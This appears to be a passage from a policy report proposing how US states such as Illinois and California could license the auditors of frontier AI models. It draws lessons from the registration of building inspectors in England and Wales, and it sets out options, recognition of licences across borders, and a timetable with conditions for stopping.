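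On 14 March, HSE (2024), the safety agency that then ran the regulator, gave experienced inspectors another 13 weeks, until 6 July. To qualify, they had to register as trainees by the original deadline, enrol with one of three assessment schemes, and not have already failed twice. HSE said there would be no further extension. Inside Housing's *BSR confirms some inspectors will need to work under supervision* reports that in July the regulator nevertheless let people who had taken their assessment continue working while they waited for the result. Everyone else who had missed the deadline could work only under supervision.

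At the end of July the register had 4,049 inspectors in England and Wales, but 1,971 of them were in the trainee class, which requires no competence assessment (Specification Online, *Registration of building inspectors grows, reports BSR*, 2024). That left 2,078 who could work unsupervised, less than half of the 4,500. Some of the others were experienced inspectors in Wales, where the deadline was 30 September, according to RICS (2024), the surveyors' professional body.

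The collapse that LABC predicted did not happen, probably in part because of the extension, but the shortage has continued. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government set up after the public inquiry into the fire, reported in May that England was about 2,000 inspectors short and that another 1,500 would probably retire by 2035. Roger's *Mind the gap* describes a gap between capacity and demand that is still widening.

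The panel traces the shortage back over decades, and councils pay less than private firms, so registration didn't cause most of it. But the new rules came when many surveyors were close to retirement. LABC's chief executive told the trade magazine Building that older surveyors were thinking of leaving rather than meeting the new requirements, and that they were desperately needed to train recruits. The panel heard similar worries about the periodic reassessment of inspectors, which it called too rigid and "exam heavy". It wants the regulator to rely more on experience and continuing training.

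This is testimony rather than a count of people who left because of an examination, but it is another reason to keep AI auditors' regular tests short.

Training replacements is slow and expensive. In March 2026 the UK government promised building control £55 million over three years, enough to train up to 700 new inspectors and improve the skills of some existing ones (*£70m funding to address building safety professional shortages*). LABC (2026) plans to recruit more than 400 trainees over three years. Even if all 700 qualify, they will fill only about a third of the present gap. The UK government's *Building Control Independent Panel report government response* (2026) accepts the panel's diagnosis and calls for carefully sequenced reform.

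Letting unassessed inspectors carry on under supervision was sensible, and AI regulators should copy it. The improvised extensions were less sensible. A regulator that promises no more delays and then grants one will find its next deadline harder to enforce. It would be better to write the conditions for extensions into the rules in advance. Regulators should also count only people who can sign without supervision, because including trainees can hide a shortage.

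### Four ways to begin

The quickest start would be to admit experienced evaluators without an examination, as Texas did with software engineers. Illinois would have its auditors on time, and the few people able to write an examination would not have to sit it. But these auditors might keep their licences for 30 years without proving that they could do the job. Experience is also an ambiguous credential, because evaluators gain it when developers give them access. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind California's register, says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want to be let back in. A long list of past clients may therefore partly reflect an evaluator's care not to upset them. The exemption is too generous if almost every applicant gets in, or if repeat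 tests find more mistakes in the work of exempt auditors than in that of other auditors.

A provisional licence avoids some of this by expiring. Independent examiners could mark a portfolio of an evaluator's past work and interview her about it, after which she could sign reports for two years, with a second auditor reviewing each one. The danger is that the provisional period never ends, because holders will ask for more time, developers will support them, and the regulator will give in because the audits can't wait. The regulator should worry if, a year before the licences expire, fewer than half of the holders have booked the examination for a full licence. It also needs to have that examination ready in time, unlike Texas, which closed its experience route seven years before it had a software examination to replace it.

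A voluntary certificate excludes nobody, so it is the safest way to find out whether an examination works. The British government cites the UK Cyber Security Council, which has written a professional standard that employers can use to judge cybersecurity specialists. But people with strong reputations may not bother to get certified, as software engineers mostly didn't. It would be a bad sign if there were fewer than 20 candidates in a year, or if none of them came from METR, AISI or the other organisations that already test frontier models. Paying people to take part would help in the first year, but it would hide how little they wanted the certificate.

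Requiring only the lead auditor to hold a licence keeps the burden small, but it also means that even fewer people will take the examination. The main risk is that the lead auditor signs off on her team's work without properly reviewing it. A regulator could ask how many hours each signatory spent on an audit and look into anyone who signs more than about three a year.

These methods work best together. Illinois could run a voluntary pilot in 2027, give lead auditors provisional licences in 2028, and require the examination once enough people had passed it. Specialists could earn endorsements from the start, but endorsements shouldn't be mandatory until there are enough biologists and security engineers to meet demand.

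The Building Control Independent Panel would not let builders choose their own regulator if it were designing the system afresh, but it expects that removing that choice will require legislation and several years of transition. AI developers have not yet built long relationships with paid auditors, so a state that wants to assign auditors by lottery will find it much easier to start that way than to switch later.

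### Recognition across borders

If Illinois, California and New York each ran their own examination, 16 candidates could end up in groups of about five. The states should share a single examination, with a short extra paper on each state's law. They would also need to agree on a pass mark, and American bar examiners have never fully agreed on theirs.

California already accepts one outside qualification. In the enacted text of AB 1405 on CalMatters, the exception for accountants includes those from other states whom California allows to practise without a local licence. An accountant from Nevada could therefore use the exception, but it wouldn't help an experienced AI evaluator from Illinois. The state agency could make regulations that treat a pass in a shared examination as evidence of competence. It should also record disciplinary action taken elsewhere, so that an auditor suspended in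 Illinois can't carry on working in California.

Federal law could supersede both states' rules. Morrison Foerster explains that the Illinois Act lets the state accept a federal regime in place of its own if the federal requirements are at least substantially equivalent and include independent audits. A developer that met the federal rules would then comply in Illinois too. If Congress licensed firms but did not test the people who sign, developers could use this provision to avoid an Illinois examination. Illinois should therefore consider signatories' competence when deciding whether a federal regime is equivalent.

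Recognition between countries is harder. Almost 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluation of frontier AI, Lost Coast Outpost reports, but that falls far short of accepting each other's evaluators. England and Wales, which share a building regulator, come close to fully recognising each other's building inspectors. An inspector pays £336 to register in either country or both, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Register as a building inspector*, but the two countries still set different deadlines in 2024.

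Countries could begin by recognising each other's results in the shared technical paper and testing local law separately. The SRA similarly excuses qualified foreign lawyers from parts of the SQE. Examiners would have to mark samples of each other's scripts, or one country could attract fees by offering an easy pass. Some limits would remain. For example, an American developer may be unable to show its work on biological weapons to a foreign auditor, even one who has passed the examination.

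### A specimen timetable

Illinois would need a new law to license auditors, because its Act gives no official that power. The software engineering examiners allowed up to three years between approval and the first exam, while California's 2025 bar exam was rushed through in six months and went badly. A compulsory exam is therefore unrealistic by January 2028 but possible by January 2030.

| Date | Step | Stop or change course if |
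|---|---|---|
| January to March 2027 | Illinois publishes its list of large developers; officials redo the demand estimate and ask evaluators whether they would sign audits | Fewer than eight people from different firms are willing: recruit abroad, or have the state do the most sensitive audits itself |
| By June 2027 | Legislators pass a licensing law; a panel drafts the competence standard, using the British skills framework due at about the same time | The law fails: continue with a voluntary certificate only |
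| October to December 2027 | Up to 100 paid evaluators take a trial examination, and experts separately rate their past work | Fewer than 50 take part: extend the trial into 2028 |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois audits begin; lead auditors sign with two-year provisional licences; California's criteria for verification organisations are due | Any developer has fewer than three eligible auditors: allow out-of-state evaluators to sign jointly with a licence holder |
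| June 2028 | First review, using the trial results | The correlation between scores and the quality of past work is below 0.1: redesign the examination and postpone everything after this date |
| October 2028 | First official sitting, in supervised centres | The software fails or two sets of markers disagree widely: cancel the results and repeat the sitting free of charge |
| 1 January 2029 | California's register opens and lists passes in the examination among auditors' credentials | California rejects the shared examination: look for other partners before the next sitting |
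| October 2029 | Second sitting, followed by a count of fully licensed lead auditors | Any developer would have fewer than three to draw from: extend provisional licences once, by six months |
| 1 January 2030 | Lead auditors must have passed; anyone who hasn't may work only under supervision | |
| June 2032 | Second review, comparing audits with repeat tests by other teams | Licensed auditors miss as many serious errors as provisional ones did: drop the examination and keep the independence rules |
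| 31 December 2032 | The licence requirement ends unless legislators renew it | |

The June 2028 limit of 0.1 is based on the size of the trial. If the true correlation between examination scores and good work were 0.3, a trial with 100 people would give a result below 0.1 only about one time in fifty. With 50 people, this would happen about one time in thirteen, so the risk of rejecting a useful examination would be higher.

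The second review will be less precise because four years of audits at six developers will produce only 24 reports, and the auditors who stay until 2032 may differ from those who left. Reviewers should compare the hundreds of individual findings in those reports and study the worst mistakes to see whether an examination could have prevented them.

Somebody outside the licensing agency should decide whether a condition for stopping has been met, because an agency that has spent five years building an examination will be reluctant to abolish it. The Illinois Auditor General, who reports to the legislature, would be a reasonable choice. The automatic end date matters because states seldom abolish a licence once people have built careers on it. Supporters of this one should have to show in 2032 that it is still worth keeping.
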